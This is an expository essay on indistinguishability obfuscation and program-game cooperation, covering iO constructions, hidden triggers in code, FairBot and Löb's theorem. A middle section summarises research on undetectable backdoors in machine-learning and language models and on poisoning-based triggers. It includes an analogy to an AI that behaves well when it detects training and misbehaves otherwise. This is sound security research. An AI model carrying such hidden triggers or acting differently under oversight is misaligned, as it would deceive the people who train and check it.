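Hsieh and colleagues designed an assumption called circular security with random opening (CRO) to avoid both problems. Its hints are the random choices that would produce certain encryptions of zero. On its own, each hint is just a random matrix. Earlier hints satisfied their equations only approximately, and the small differences revealed information about the errors. CRO's hints leave no such differences because they satisfy their equations exactly. An attacker would have to combine the hint with the encrypted data in some less obvious way, and Hsieh and colleagues don't know how to do that with current methods.

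This makes CRO a better target for cryptanalysts, but they have had very little time to attack it. *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025) combines NTRU, an older lattice problem, with a new assumption that cryptanalysts have also had very little time to attack.

Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) narrow the problem in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*. They show that, given LWE, an obfuscator for pseudorandom functions is enough to build iO for all programs. Designers can therefore concentrate on functions whose outputs look random, which removes one source of unwanted information, but they still need a secure obfuscator for those functions.

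### Diamond iO

In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) try to remove the overhead of bootstrapping by replacing the encryptions inside decryptions with matrix multiplication. For each input bit, the obfuscator publishes one matrix for 0 and another for 1. The user starts with a published vector and multiplies it by the matching matrix for each bit in turn. The result encodes the whole input, and the user combines it with the encrypted program to get the output. For a 64-bit input, 128 matrices are enough to encode all 2⁶⁴ possible inputs.

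Each matrix also changes the secret key used in the encoding, so different inputs get different keys. If two inputs shared a key, the user could subtract one encoding from the other, cancel the part they had in common and recover the key. Diamond iO uses these matrices only to encode the input. According to Buterin, earlier designers used similar matrices to run the entire program, which turned out to be insecure.

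The scheme relies on LWE, private-coin evasive LWE and a new assumption, all-product LWE, under which the encodings for all the inputs look random together even though their keys are products of the same few matrices. The proof for general programs also treats a hash function as an idealised object.

Hsieh and colleagues' counterexample breaks private-coin evasive LWE, the general assumption behind diamond iO's proof. It does not apply directly to diamond iO, which remains unbroken. Suegami says designers can block the attacks by rounding certain values or fixing an honestly designed pseudorandom function. Suegami and colleagues also argue that all-product LWE avoids a known attack on earlier schemes that multiplied matrices in this way.

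Suegami and colleagues estimate that their method of encoding the input is at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster than bootstrapping. However, this speeds up only one step. Decryption still takes most of the time, and the matrix step takes less than 10⁻³¹% of the total evaluation time. Even if the matrix step took a nanosecond, the whole evaluation would take more than 10²⁴ seconds, or about two million times the age of the universe. Buterin calls the running time "planetary" rather than "galactic" and thinks a few more optimisations might make some uses possible, but the estimate suggests that those optimisations would have to be enormous.

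Suegami's team, Machina iO, has also written software for a simplified version. Obfuscating a circuit with 4 input bits can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file, according to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*. Such a circuit has 16 possible inputs, so if it gives one bit of output, a table of all its outputs fits in two bytes.

Even this software did not provide full iO when Suegami described it in 2025. It hid a fixed key rather than a whole circuit, left out the final conversion to iO, and used a pseudorandom function that the team couldn't prove secure. Suegami also warned that the chosen parameters might be too optimistic.

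*MachinaIO* proposes running large programs outside the obfuscator, following an idea from Garg and colleagues. The user runs the program on encrypted data and produces a short proof of having done so correctly. The obfuscated part only checks this proof and decrypts the answer. But lattice-based proofs of this kind take up more than 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits, while the team's software could handle only a few input bits.

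Following the security proof exactly would also require some parameters to grow in proportion to 2ᴸ for an input of L bits. The team plans to ignore this requirement until it builds a production system. Its smaller parameters may still be safe, but the proof doesn't cover them.

The *Machina iO* roadmap from PSE, the Ethereum Foundation group that includes the project's team, set a target of 64-bit inputs for the third quarter of 2026. It describes this as the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale" and rates the project as 10% complete.

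### Local mixing

In *Towards General-Purpose Program Obfuscation via Local Mixing*, Canetti, Chamon and colleagues obfuscate a circuit by repeatedly replacing small groups of gates with different groups that do the same thing, without using lattices or bilinear maps. This resembles ordinary obfuscation, but the replacements are random and they try to state exactly what the method's security depends on.

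The obfuscator first converts the program into a reversible circuit, which can run backwards as well as forwards. Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) gives the example of a three-wire gate that flips the third wire unless the first is 0 and the second is 1. Two of these gates can replace any standard two-input gate, so an adder for two-bit numbers grows from 8 gates to 16.

Reversible gates are easy to disguise. The gates used here cancel out when applied twice in a row, so the obfuscator can insert a pair anywhere in the circuit. It can then swap neighbouring gates that don't affect each other and rewrite small sections until the original pair is no longer recognisable. The outputs of a long random circuit of reversible gates can also keep looking random, whereas AND gates lose information because they give the same output for 00, 01 and 10.

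Reversibility creates new leaks, since a reader could run the circuit backwards or put unexpected values on its spare wires. The obfuscator therefore adds gates before mixing so that doing either reveals nothing.

Canetti and colleagues show that an obfuscator for random circuits of limited length would be enough to build iO for all circuits. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (2026) adapts the approach to quantum circuits and says its security rests on this fairly weak kind of obfuscation and an assumption about pseudorandomness. Neither follows from a well-studied mathematical problem. Hsieh and colleagues note that no quantum attack on local mixing is known, but consider its security poorly understood.

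Buterin compares local mixing to the design of hash functions, which cryptographers trust without a proof because decades of attacks have failed. He calls local mixing "a wild and risky bet", since attempts to hide keys by scrambling code have a long record of failure. The designers of local mixing are willing to accept a large increase in program size, and hope that AI can fit decades' worth of attacks and repairs into a few years.

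### AI and confidence in the assumptions

In July 2026, two groups used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to solve the same open problem in cryptography and submitted their papers on the same day, as Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*. One paper was by Ragavan and the other by Prabhanjan Ananth and Sahai. Ragavan and Sahai have both worked on iO, but this problem concerned unclonable encryption, which uses quantum states to prevent anyone from splitting an encrypted message into two usable copies. The papers prove, without relying on unproved assumptions, that an efficient version exists, but they don't weaken any assumption behind iO.

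AI could still find such an attack. Pimpale (2026) warns in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI mathematics might break the assumptions behind public-key encryption. The iO schemes depend on assumptions of the same type, usually several at once, so breaking one could leave a scheme without a proof of security.

People trust a hardness assumption largely because skilled attackers have tried to break it and failed. LWE has survived more than two decades of attempts, whereas CRO and all-product LWE date from 2025. If AI makes attacks much easier to try, people could come to trust a new assumption sooner, but LWE's record against human attackers would also become weaker evidence that it is secure. At the July workshop, Sahai encouraged cryptographers to be more open to inventing new assumptions. For a player choosing a scheme today, an assumption that has faced only a year of attacks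 is a poor basis for protecting anything valuable.

### What a player could deploy now

No player can yet use iO in a program game. The opponent's program is part of the input, and even a short program of 1,000 bytes is 8,000 bits long, whereas the input in Machina iO's test was 4 bits.

If a program has very short inputs, its owner can publish a table of its outputs instead of its code. The selling program with 1,024 possible offers needs a table of 1,024 bits, or 128 bytes. A program with 30 input bits and one output bit needs 128 megabytes. These tables hide everything except the program's behaviour and rely on no assumptions. A table is not feasible for HandshakeBot, because its challenge alone is 128 bits long.

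Special hardware can handle larger programs. *HOP* (Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues, 2017) describes a system in which a trusted processor runs a program that the user can't read. This can give security close to that of a black box, because the impossibility theorem applies only to software and the user never holds the complete working program. But the opponent has to trust the processor's maker, and researchers have published dozens of attacks on commercial processors designed to give similar protection. Some extract the key that a processor uses to certify which program it is running, and a player with that key could certify one program and run another.

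A player can also keep the program on a private server and answer queries, which hides the code without special hardware. The opponent then has no direct evidence of what the server is running. If the player has to hand over the code itself, ordinary obfuscation is the only general method fast enough to use, and it only makes the code harder to read. However, cryptographers can hide some programs that just check for a secret input, assuming only that LWE is hard.

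## Conditions in code that a reader cannot find

A player might publish a program and promise that it never defects against an opponent that cooperates in its trial run. A single counterexample would disprove the promise, but confirming it means ruling out a defection on every possible input. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 bytes, so nobody can do this by running the program on each one. Having the program's full source code doesn't always help either.

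### Hiding a password

A program can store f(p), where p is a password and f is a one-way function, and compare it with f(x) for each input x, much as a website checks logins against scrambled passwords. A reader of the code can see that there is a password but can't work out what it is.

This falls short of virtual black-box (VBB) security. A reader could output the first bit of f(p), but no simulator could work out that bit from queries without finding p. A one-way function may also reveal part of its input. For example, a function can still be one-way if it scrambles the first half of its input and copies out the second half.

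Cryptographers call a program that accepts exactly one input a point function. In 1997, Ran Canetti showed how to hide the accepted input p by storing a random group element r together with rᵖ. The program checks an input x by computing rˣ and comparing it with rᵖ. The stored values differ each time the owner obfuscates the program. The proof relies on a variant of the Diffie–Hellman assumption closely related to SXDH.

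In *On obfuscating point functions* (2005), Wee used a more general assumption and a slightly relaxed version of the VBB definition. He assumed that there is a one-way permutation (a one-way function that matches inputs and outputs one to one) that any efficient attacker can invert on at most a polynomial number of inputs. Ordinary one-way functions allow far more exceptions. An attacker who can invert a 2⁻⁶⁴ share of 128-bit inputs will almost certainly fail on a random one. But that share contains 2⁶⁴ passwords, and VBB security has to protect every password. Under Wee's assumption, there are so few weak passwords that a simulator can store a list of them and try each one.

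Wee also proved that a similar assumption is necessary. Goldwasser and Kalai showed that his construction protects only against readers who have no extra information about the password.

### Compute and compare

A compute-and-compare program applies an efficient function f to its input x and accepts if the result equals a target y. A password check is the special case in which f leaves the input unchanged. *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE* (Wichs and Zirdelis, 2017) showed how to hide both f and y when y is unpredictable even to someone who knows f, assuming only that learning with errors (LWE) is hard. It also showed how to hide programs that release a secret message when f(x) = y. Goyal, Koppula and Waters independently reached essentially the same result.

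As in the first iO candidate, the obfuscator publishes matrices, and the user multiplies those that match the input x. For each output bit of f, the result is approximately SA, where S is a product of secret matrices and A is one of two final matrices, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1. The obfuscator chooses the final matrices so that those for the bits of y sum to zero. If f(x) = y, the user's results therefore sum to almost zero. Otherwise, the total looks random under the LWE assumption.

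Both programs in Barak and colleagues' impossibility proof are of this type. Lock outputs β if its input is α, while Tester runs its input on α and checks whether the result is β. An owner can safely publish an obfuscated version of either alone. Publishing both breaks the condition on the target because someone who knows α can get β by running Lock, and HandshakeBot fails for the same reason.

These programs are evasive, meaning that they almost certainly reject any input that someone chooses without knowing the secret. The lecture notes *Lecture 9* point out that a simulator therefore needs no queries and can assume that every answer is a rejection. Readers can't get such a program to accept anything, but Wichs and Zirdelis explain that it is useful to people who know more about y than the reader does.

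### A trigger that may not exist

A condition can be in plain view without a reader being able to tell whether any input satisfies it. Let G be a generator like the one in Sahai and Waters's encryption program, which stretches λ random bits into 2λ bits that look random. A player takes a program P that keeps the promise and adds one line:

> If the string s in the first comment of the opponent's text satisfies G(s) = t, defect.

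The constant t appears in the code. If the owner picked a random s and set t = G(s), anyone who knows s can make the program defect. If the owner picked t at random, almost certainly no string works, since a random t is an output of G with probability at most 2^−λ.

A reader who could tell these two programs apart could also tell G's outputs from random strings, which contradicts the security of G. Cryptographers can build G from any one-way function. So if one-way functions exist, no efficient reader can reliably check the promise, however clearly the owner has written the code.

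A cautious opponent could reject every program that contains such a line, since an honest owner has no use for one. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) prevents this by hiding the line.

### Why obfuscation hides the trigger

The proof compares three obfuscated programs of the same size:

- **Harmless** is P, padded with gates that do nothing.
- **Empty** is P with the extra line and a random t.
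- **Armed** is P with the extra line and t = G(s) for a random s.

With probability at least 1 − 2^−λ, no string satisfies the condition in Empty, so Harmless and Empty behave identically on every input. They are also the same size, so an efficient reader can't tell them apart once iO has obfuscated them.

An efficient reader can't tell Empty from Armed either. If one could, anyone could test whether a string t came from G by writing t into the extra line, obfuscating the program and giving the result to that reader. That test would break G. The argument requires the obfuscator to be efficient.

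The reader's advantage in telling Harmless from Armed is therefore at most the sum of the advantage against iO, 2^−λ, and the advantage against G, all of which are negligible. If an efficient test approves 99% of obfuscated harmless programs, it also approves 99% of obfuscated armed ones, up to a negligible difference.

Computing G takes extra gates, so owners of harmless programs must pad them to leave room for an unused trigger. An opponent who knew the exact size of P could insist on an obfuscated text with no spare room, but an owner who is hiding P has little reason to reveal its size.

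*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) applies this argument to machine-learning models. In its example, a bank buys a loan-approval model from a dishonest consultancy, which could then sell guaranteed approvals by telling applicants which minor details to change. The argument assumes that honest developers also obfuscate their models, since obfuscation would otherwise look suspicious.

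The trigger also requires a digital signature on the rest of the input. Without the signature, someone who saw one triggered input could copy s into another input.

Kalavasis and colleagues explain why a hard logic puzzle couldn't replace t. Even if no efficient algorithm can solve every puzzle, some algorithm may have the solution to a particular puzzle built in. The owner therefore needs a way to generate puzzles that any efficient reader will almost always fail to solve, and G provides this.

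Unlike the constructions based on iO, the version with the visible line would run on any computer today.

### Whether reading can do more than running

These triggers are examples of a more general difficulty. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide from any program's text whether the function it computes has a given property, unless every such function has the property or none does. The theorem applies to programs that may run forever. For a circuit, a reader could settle the question by trying every input, so the difficulty depends on whether there is a faster way.

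Barak and colleagues proposed a version of Rice's theorem for circuits. They conjectured that if an efficient algorithm can decide a property of a circuit's behaviour by reading the circuit, then an efficient algorithm can also decide it from queries and the circuit's size. For example, a single query is enough to find out whether a program cooperates on one particular input.

"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" shows that, if one-way functions exist, a variant of the scaled-down Rice's theorem conjecture is false. In this variant, the algorithm has to be right only for a chosen collection of circuits. The counterexample uses unobfuscatable programs, whose secrets can be recovered only by reading their code. This doesn't refute the original conjecture, which concerns algorithms that give the right answer for every circuit.

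*Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) calls the original conjecture the Black-Box Hypothesis. Confirming from queries alone that a program with n input bits never defects takes about 2ⁿ queries. If the hypothesis is true, no efficient algorithm can confirm this from the code either. Such an algorithm would exist if P equalled NP, so proving the hypothesis would also prove that P ≠ NP.

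Disproving the hypothesis may be just as hard. Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture that it is false only if there is a fairly fast algorithm for Circuit-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1. They prove this for properties that can change when a single output changes. "Defects on an odd number of inputs" is an extreme example, since changing the action on any one input always changes whether the property holds.

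Suppose an efficient reader could decide that property for any program. To find out whether a circuit C ever outputs 1, one would proceed as follows:

1. Use a standard randomised method to turn C into a short list of circuits. If C never outputs 1, neither do they. If it does, then with probability at least 1/2, one of them outputs 1 on exactly one input.
2. For each circuit on the list, take a simple program and reverse its action wherever that circuit outputs 1.
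3. Ask the reader whether the number of defections is still odd or even, as before. If the answer has changed, C outputs 1 on some input.

For other properties, only some changes matter, so the method also moves the altered input to a random position. If exponentially many positions matter for some program with a small enough circuit, Impagliazzo and colleagues get a method for Circuit-SAT far faster than trying all 2ⁿ inputs, though it may need different built-in advice for each input length.

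These results concern readers who are right about every circuit. They don't rule out a checker that fails only on strange programs nobody would submit. The trigger based on G is a bigger problem for the reader, because an owner can produce as many difficult cases as they like.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A player might not need to find a trigger in advance if they could recognise it when it appeared. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both know the class of functions the attacker can use, and each function gives a yes-or-no output.

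1. The attacker chooses a function f from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but a random input must reveal a difference with probability at most ε.
4. The defender receives either f with a new random input or f* with x*, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which.

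The defender sees the function's full code. The attacker must choose f before seeing x*, because otherwise they could cheat by removing a trigger instead of adding one. For example, f could output 1 only at x*, and f* could output 1 only at some other random input. Whichever function the defender received, it would have one random exception, unrelated to the random input that came with it, so the defender could only guess.

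A defender with unlimited computing power usually wins if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. The best defender's chance of error is proportional to dε, up to a maximum of 1/2. Programs of 1,000 bytes have a VC dimension of at most 8,000, since there are only 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ of them.

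The defender runs the function on a random sample of inputs, uses the results to predict its output on the suspect input, and repeats this with new samples. If most predictions disagree with the actual output, the defender raises the alarm. Each sample has to be small enough that it will probably miss the inputs where f* differs from f. If ε is one in a billion, a sample of 200 million inputs is small enough. With d = 8,000, the defender then makes a mistake in at most about one game in 8,000.

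Making these predictions can take exponential time. But if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from random examples, an efficient defender can use the same method.

Efficient defence is impossible for circuits in general if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist. Christiano and colleagues prove this using the punctured keys that Sahai and Waters introduced. The attacker's f is an obfuscated pseudorandom function F with key K and one output bit. Once the attacker knows x*, they puncture K at x*, store the opposite of F(K, x*) in the program as the output for x*, and obfuscate the program to get f*. The functions f and f* differ only at x*.

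If the attacker had stored the correct bit, the program would have behaved exactly like f, so iO would have made the two indistinguishable. Someone with only the punctured key can't tell the correct bit from its opposite, because F(K, x*) looks random to them. The defender therefore can't do noticeably better than guessing, even if they know x*.

This proof depends on a function whose outputs look random, so its other outputs don't reveal what it should output at x*. Most strategies in a program game are more predictable, so if a program has cooperated with every similar opponent, a sudden defection stands out. The trigger based on G may be impossible to find beforehand but obvious once someone uses it.

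Christiano and colleagues intend their game as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates when it detects signs of training and misbehaves otherwise. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their iO construction.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a related limit on triggers that an attacker plants through training. Suppose the attacker can influence the model only by labelling training examples according to whether they satisfy a secret condition. If training plants the condition, the training procedure must have learned it from the labels, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and recover a working version of it.

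Kaneko tested planting and recovering a hidden condition in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, both tasks became easier together as the number of examples grew. When recovering the condition required solving a problem closely related to learning with errors (LWE), success at both stayed at chance level. A defender may still struggle to get examples of the trigger. Kaneko's result gives no protection against a player who writes the program directly, as players in a program game usually do.

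### What a cautious player can demand

One defence is to accept only programs in a form that is easy to check, such as read-once branching programs, which are flow charts that test each input bit at most once. Impagliazzo and colleagues point out that a reader can follow the paths through the chart to find out quickly whether such a program ever outputs 1, while finding out by queries alone could take exponential time.

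Christiano and colleagues have a quick way to spot triggers in decision trees, which check one input bit at each step to pick a branch and give their output at a leaf. A uniformly random input reaches a particular leaf 30 steps down with probability 2⁻³⁰. If the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, the input therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of going that deep.

If f and f* disagree at x*, they also disagree on every other input that follows the same path through each tree. When ε is below 2⁻⁶⁰, the two paths together must check more than 60 bits, so at least one is more than 30 steps long. The long path is almost certainly the one through f*, because x* was picked at random after the attacker chose f. The defender can therefore flag any input whose path is at least 30 steps long, without running the tree on any other input.

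Many strategies cannot be written in these languages. Reciprocator, for example, has to run its opponent's code, and a language in which players can write an interpreter for arbitrary code also lets them compute G.

The players could avoid this problem by agreeing on a simple form for their programs. A trusted interpreter would run the opponent in ten standard trials, and each player would submit only a table of how to respond to the results. If each trial ends in cooperation or defection, the table has 1,024 rows, and the opponent can check them all. Ten yes-or-no results are also too few to encode a 128-bit trigger. However, the table reveals its owner's whole strategy, although the reasons behind it stay private.

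Less restrictive forms are harder to check. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for formulas, circuits where each gate's output feeds only one other gate. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats a defender who looks for inputs that put some gate in an unusual state. It contains a trigger that affects just one input, yet every gate receives each combination of values at least an eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula exposes the rare condition, so a better defence might start by simplifying the code.

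Another option is to change the input at random before the program sees it. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest adding noise to the least significant digits of a model's input, or having another language model correct typos that might conceal a trigger. In a program game, the input is the other player's program, so that player could remove the comments and rewrite the code without changing its behaviour, which would destroy a trigger in the text. But a hidden condition could instead read s from the program's actions in 128 trial runs, and rewriting the code doesn't change those actions. Kalavasis and colleagues also expect attackers to find ways around the defences they suggest.

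Random changes work better when nearby inputs should produce similar outputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that a defender can remove some triggers from a model this way if the model is smooth enough. A defender can also use a known mathematical pattern. If f should be linear, the defender can compute f(x) as f(x + r) − f(r) for a random r, which avoids running the program on the suspect input x. Programs that respond to source code rarely have such a pattern, since changing one character can completely change what the opponent does.

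A player can also ask the owner for help. In Christiano and colleagues' construction, anyone with the original key K could expose the trigger by comparing the program's output with F(K, x*). An owner who wants to keep such a key secret would need another way to show that the program behaves as promised, such as a proof that reveals nothing else.

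## How each way of cooperating through code fares under obfuscation

A player who can't check what an obfuscated program does might still be able to cooperate with it. CliqueBot only compares the opponent's text with its own. Other programs search for a proof of what the opponent's program will do, or run it. Obfuscation changes a program's text but not its behaviour, so it affects these approaches differently. The papers that introduced the cooperative programs don't consider obfuscation, so the conclusions below are deductions from the published definitions, except where a paper is named.

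### What "this program" refers to

All these programs refer to their own text. CliqueBot compares its text with the opponent's, and the others check how the opponent's program would act if it received their text. A program can store a copy of its text, as Howard's does, or the shared computer can supply the text as a second input.

After obfuscation, only the second method works. The obfuscated program behaves as before, so it still uses its stored copy of the original text. Suppose player 1 obfuscates a published program that runs the opponent's program on the stored text and copies its action. Player 2 submits a program that cooperates with the published text and defects against everything else. Player 2's program cooperates in the trial run, so player 1's program cooperates. In the real game, player 2's program receives the obfuscated text and defects, so player 2 gets a payoff of 5 and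 player 1 gets 0.

From here on, the shared computer gives each program its own submitted text as input. A program must then accept inputs at least as long as itself, which no circuit can do. The general constructions of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) require input length to be capped before obfuscation, so they don't fully cover such programs.

### Comparing texts

Two players who obfuscate CliqueBot separately will almost certainly get different texts, because obfuscators make random choices. Jain and colleagues define iO as a probabilistic algorithm, and an efficient one has to be probabilistic.

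Unless P = NP, an efficient obfuscator must make random choices to be secure. If it made none, a reader trying to tell which of two equivalent circuits the owner had obfuscated could obfuscate both and see which result matched the owner's. The obfuscator could prevent this only by turning both circuits into the same text. Comparing obfuscated texts would then be a fast test of whether two circuits are equivalent, and such a test exists only if P = NP.

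Separately obfuscated CliqueBots therefore defect against each other, and each player gets 1. The players can avoid this if one of them obfuscates the program and sends the result, a string X, to the other. Both players then submit X, so the texts match and both programs cooperate.

The comparison works even if nobody understands X. If X is deterministic, two copies given the same inputs take the same action. The players can run X on itself once beforehand to check that this action is cooperation.

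This doesn't tell player 2 what X does when it meets a different text. If player 1 wrote X, it might contain a hidden trigger that makes it cooperate with some other program, which player 1 then submits and which defects. Player 2 would get 0. The players can prevent this by leaving the comparison readable and obfuscating only what follows it:

> If the opponent's text differs from this text anywhere, defect. Otherwise, run the obfuscated part below and play the action it returns.

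The comparison covers the obfuscated part too, so any change to it leads to defection. If the obfuscated part has no other inputs and makes no random choices, it always returns the same action, and player 2 can learn that action by running it.

A shared text still can't hide a separate secret for each player. Whoever obfuscates it knows what it contains, and the other player has to submit it without being able to read it. If the players agree on the original program and the obfuscator's random choices, each can produce the same obfuscated text independently, but it then hides its contents only from outsiders.

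Howard's looser comparison lets players hide more. If the programs compare only the subroutines that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players can leave those readable and obfuscate the rest of their programs separately. This is safe as long as the hidden code can't change the action that the readable subroutine chooses.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot that doesn't need its opponent's text to match its own. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Peano arithmetic can express statements about programs because their texts can be encoded as numbers. If everything provable in Peano arithmetic is true, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

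FairBot is an idealisation, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement has a proof. DupocBot, the "defect unless proof of cooperation" program that Critch and colleagues study, looks only for proofs of up to k characters. Their version checks every string up to that length, in alphabetical order, to see whether it is a valid proof.

Two such programs cooperate when they meet if k is large enough. This is not obvious, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and both searches might seem bound to fail. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what the programs would do, around 95% predicted defection.

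The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Under this theorem, if Peano arithmetic can prove a statement of the form "if p is provable, then p is true", it can also prove p.

For two FairBots, let A be the statement that player 1's program cooperates and B the statement that player 2's program does. The argument has four steps:

1. Player 1's code shows that if B is provable, A is true.
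2. Player 2's code shows that if A is provable, B is true.
3. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both are true by the first two steps.
4. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself. It therefore proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B are true", and by Löb's theorem it also proves "A and B".

Each FairBot therefore has a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proof searches with a length limit, such as DupocBot's.

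This kind of cooperation survives changes that would defeat CliqueBot. Barasz and colleagues point out that two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and, in some cases, use different proof systems. But the first two steps of the argument depend on facts about the programs' code. An obfuscator deliberately produces what Critch and colleagues call "spaghetti code". They note that an opponent written this way gets nothing for cooperating with DupocBot, which rewards only cooperation that it can verify.

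### A short proof that is infeasible to find

Obfuscation doesn't always prevent a proof. If the opponent's program runs quickly, DupocBot can prove what it does with a step-by-step record of the run. Duclaux and colleagues describe simulation and proof as "two sides of the same coin" for this reason. DupocBot can therefore still find a proof of cooperation when an obfuscated program always cooperates, provided k is large enough for the record.

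A record of another DupocBot's search can't fit into k characters, because that search may go through every string of up to k characters. Two DupocBots therefore have to use the shortcut that Löb's theorem provides, which requires each to establish that the other's program cooperates if it finds a proof. Obfuscation hides this part of the program's logic.

There may still be a short proof. Suppose the owner obfuscated a program P with random choices r and got the text X. A proof about X could then go as follows:

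1. State P and r, and show that running the obfuscator on them produces X.
2. Prove that the obfuscator never changes a program's behaviour.
3. Prove that P cooperates.

The second step is realistic. *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs*, by Jain, Jin and colleagues, reports that many cryptographic schemes that never make errors can be proved correct in PV. This is a fairly weak logical theory that Stephen Cook introduced in 1975 to capture reasoning with efficient algorithms. But the proof about X contains P and r, which the owner wanted to hide.

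There might be another proof that doesn't mention P or r, but in some cases no efficient method can find any proof. For example, a program could feed all 2¹²⁸ strings of 128 bits, one after another, to an obfuscated circuit Z, defecting if Z ever outputs 1 and cooperating otherwise.

Suppose the owner made Z by obfuscating a circuit that always outputs 0. The program then cooperates, and there is a short proof of the kind just described. Now suppose Z instead contains a hidden trigger and outputs 1 on a string s only if G(s) = t, where G is the generator from the earlier examples and t is one of its outputs. The program then defects, so a sound proof system can't prove that it cooperates.

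If an efficient searcher often found a proof in the harmless case, it could tell the two versions of Z apart. By the earlier argument about hidden triggers, no efficient reader can do this if iO and G are secure. So the searcher must almost always fail in the harmless case, even though a short proof exists.

This example takes far too long to run, but so does DupocBot's exhaustive search. Because that search is not efficient, neither iO nor virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation guarantees any protection against it. If k is large enough to fit the proof containing P and r, the alphabetical search will eventually reach that proof or an earlier one. The theorem that DupocBots cooperate should therefore also hold for obfuscated DupocBots with a larger k. Critch's version of the theorem also lets a program search longer when its opponent's text is longer, which would help with the length that obfuscation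 adds.

No real computer could carry out this search. With an alphabet of 64 characters, there are 2⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible proofs of exactly 10,000 characters, and a proof about an obfuscated program could be much longer. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld doubts that anyone could prove much about practical programs, even without obfuscation.

Critch and colleagues suggest speeding up the search between readable programs by starting both with the known proof that DupocBots cooperate. The programs then finish in a fraction of a second. If the programs are obfuscated, their owners would have to supply suitable proofs. The obvious ones reveal P and r, so the owners would need proofs that reveal nothing beyond what they prove.

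### Proofs that don't depend on the hidden code

Critch and colleagues also describe CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent"), which cooperates if it finds a proof of that implication and defects otherwise.

Suppose both players submit the same obfuscated version of CIMCIC, a deterministic program X. CIMCIC then has to prove "if X cooperates with X, then X cooperates with X", which is true whatever X contains and takes one line to prove. DupocBot has to prove outright that X cooperates with X, which isn't automatically true. If the players obfuscate CIMCIC separately, the two programs have different texts and the one-line proof no longer works.

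### Obfuscating programs that are provably equivalent

A short proof that two programs behave identically can help to hide them. Jain and Jin use such proofs in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence* to extend iO to programs with inputs of any length, which program games require.

Existing security proofs for iO handle inputs one at a time, so designers have to limit the input length. The proofs seem to need some way to check that the two programs are equivalent. If the programs differed on even one input, an attacker could tell them apart by trying that input, without solving any hard mathematical problem.

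Jain and Jin replace the input-by-input check with a short proof that the programs are equivalent. For circuits, they use the proof to construct a series of intermediate circuits between the two. Each circuit differs from the next in so few gates that the changed part can be checked quickly by brute force. Their obfuscator works gate by gate, so each change affects only a small part of the obfuscated text. For programs with unlimited input length, their result covers pairs whose equivalence has a proof in PV. It assumes learning with errors (LWE), one-way functions and iO for circuits.

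Reciprocator and Accountant from the earlier example should be easy to prove equivalent. They run the same trial, so a proof only has to show that they respond in the same way to each of the trial's two possible results. The proof wouldn't help a reader tell which one the owner had obfuscated.

Jain, Jin and colleagues point out that not every pair of equivalent programs can be proved equivalent in PV. Full iO for inputs of unlimited length remains an open problem. The proof-searching program and its more suspicious version from the earlier example are a natural example of a difficult pair. They behave identically as long as the proof system never proves both that an opponent will cooperate and that it will defect.

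Suppose both versions search all proofs in Peano arithmetic up to a limit that grows with the opponent's text. Proving that they always agree would require proving that Peano arithmetic contains no contradictions. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove this about itself unless it does contain a contradiction, and PV, which is weaker, can't prove it either. Jain and Jin's result therefore doesn't guarantee that obfuscation would hide which version the owner chose.

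### Running the opponent's program

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) proposes a program that needs neither matching texts nor proofs:

> With probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise, run the opponent's program on this program's text and copy its action.

Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. When two of these grounded programs play each other, each may simulate the other, which may start another simulation, and so on. Every run has a probability ε of cooperating immediately, so the chain ends with probability 1, after an average of nine simulated runs if ε = 0.1. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy it.

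A program that always defects still benefits from the grounded program's occasional unconditional cooperation. It earns 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of

> 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

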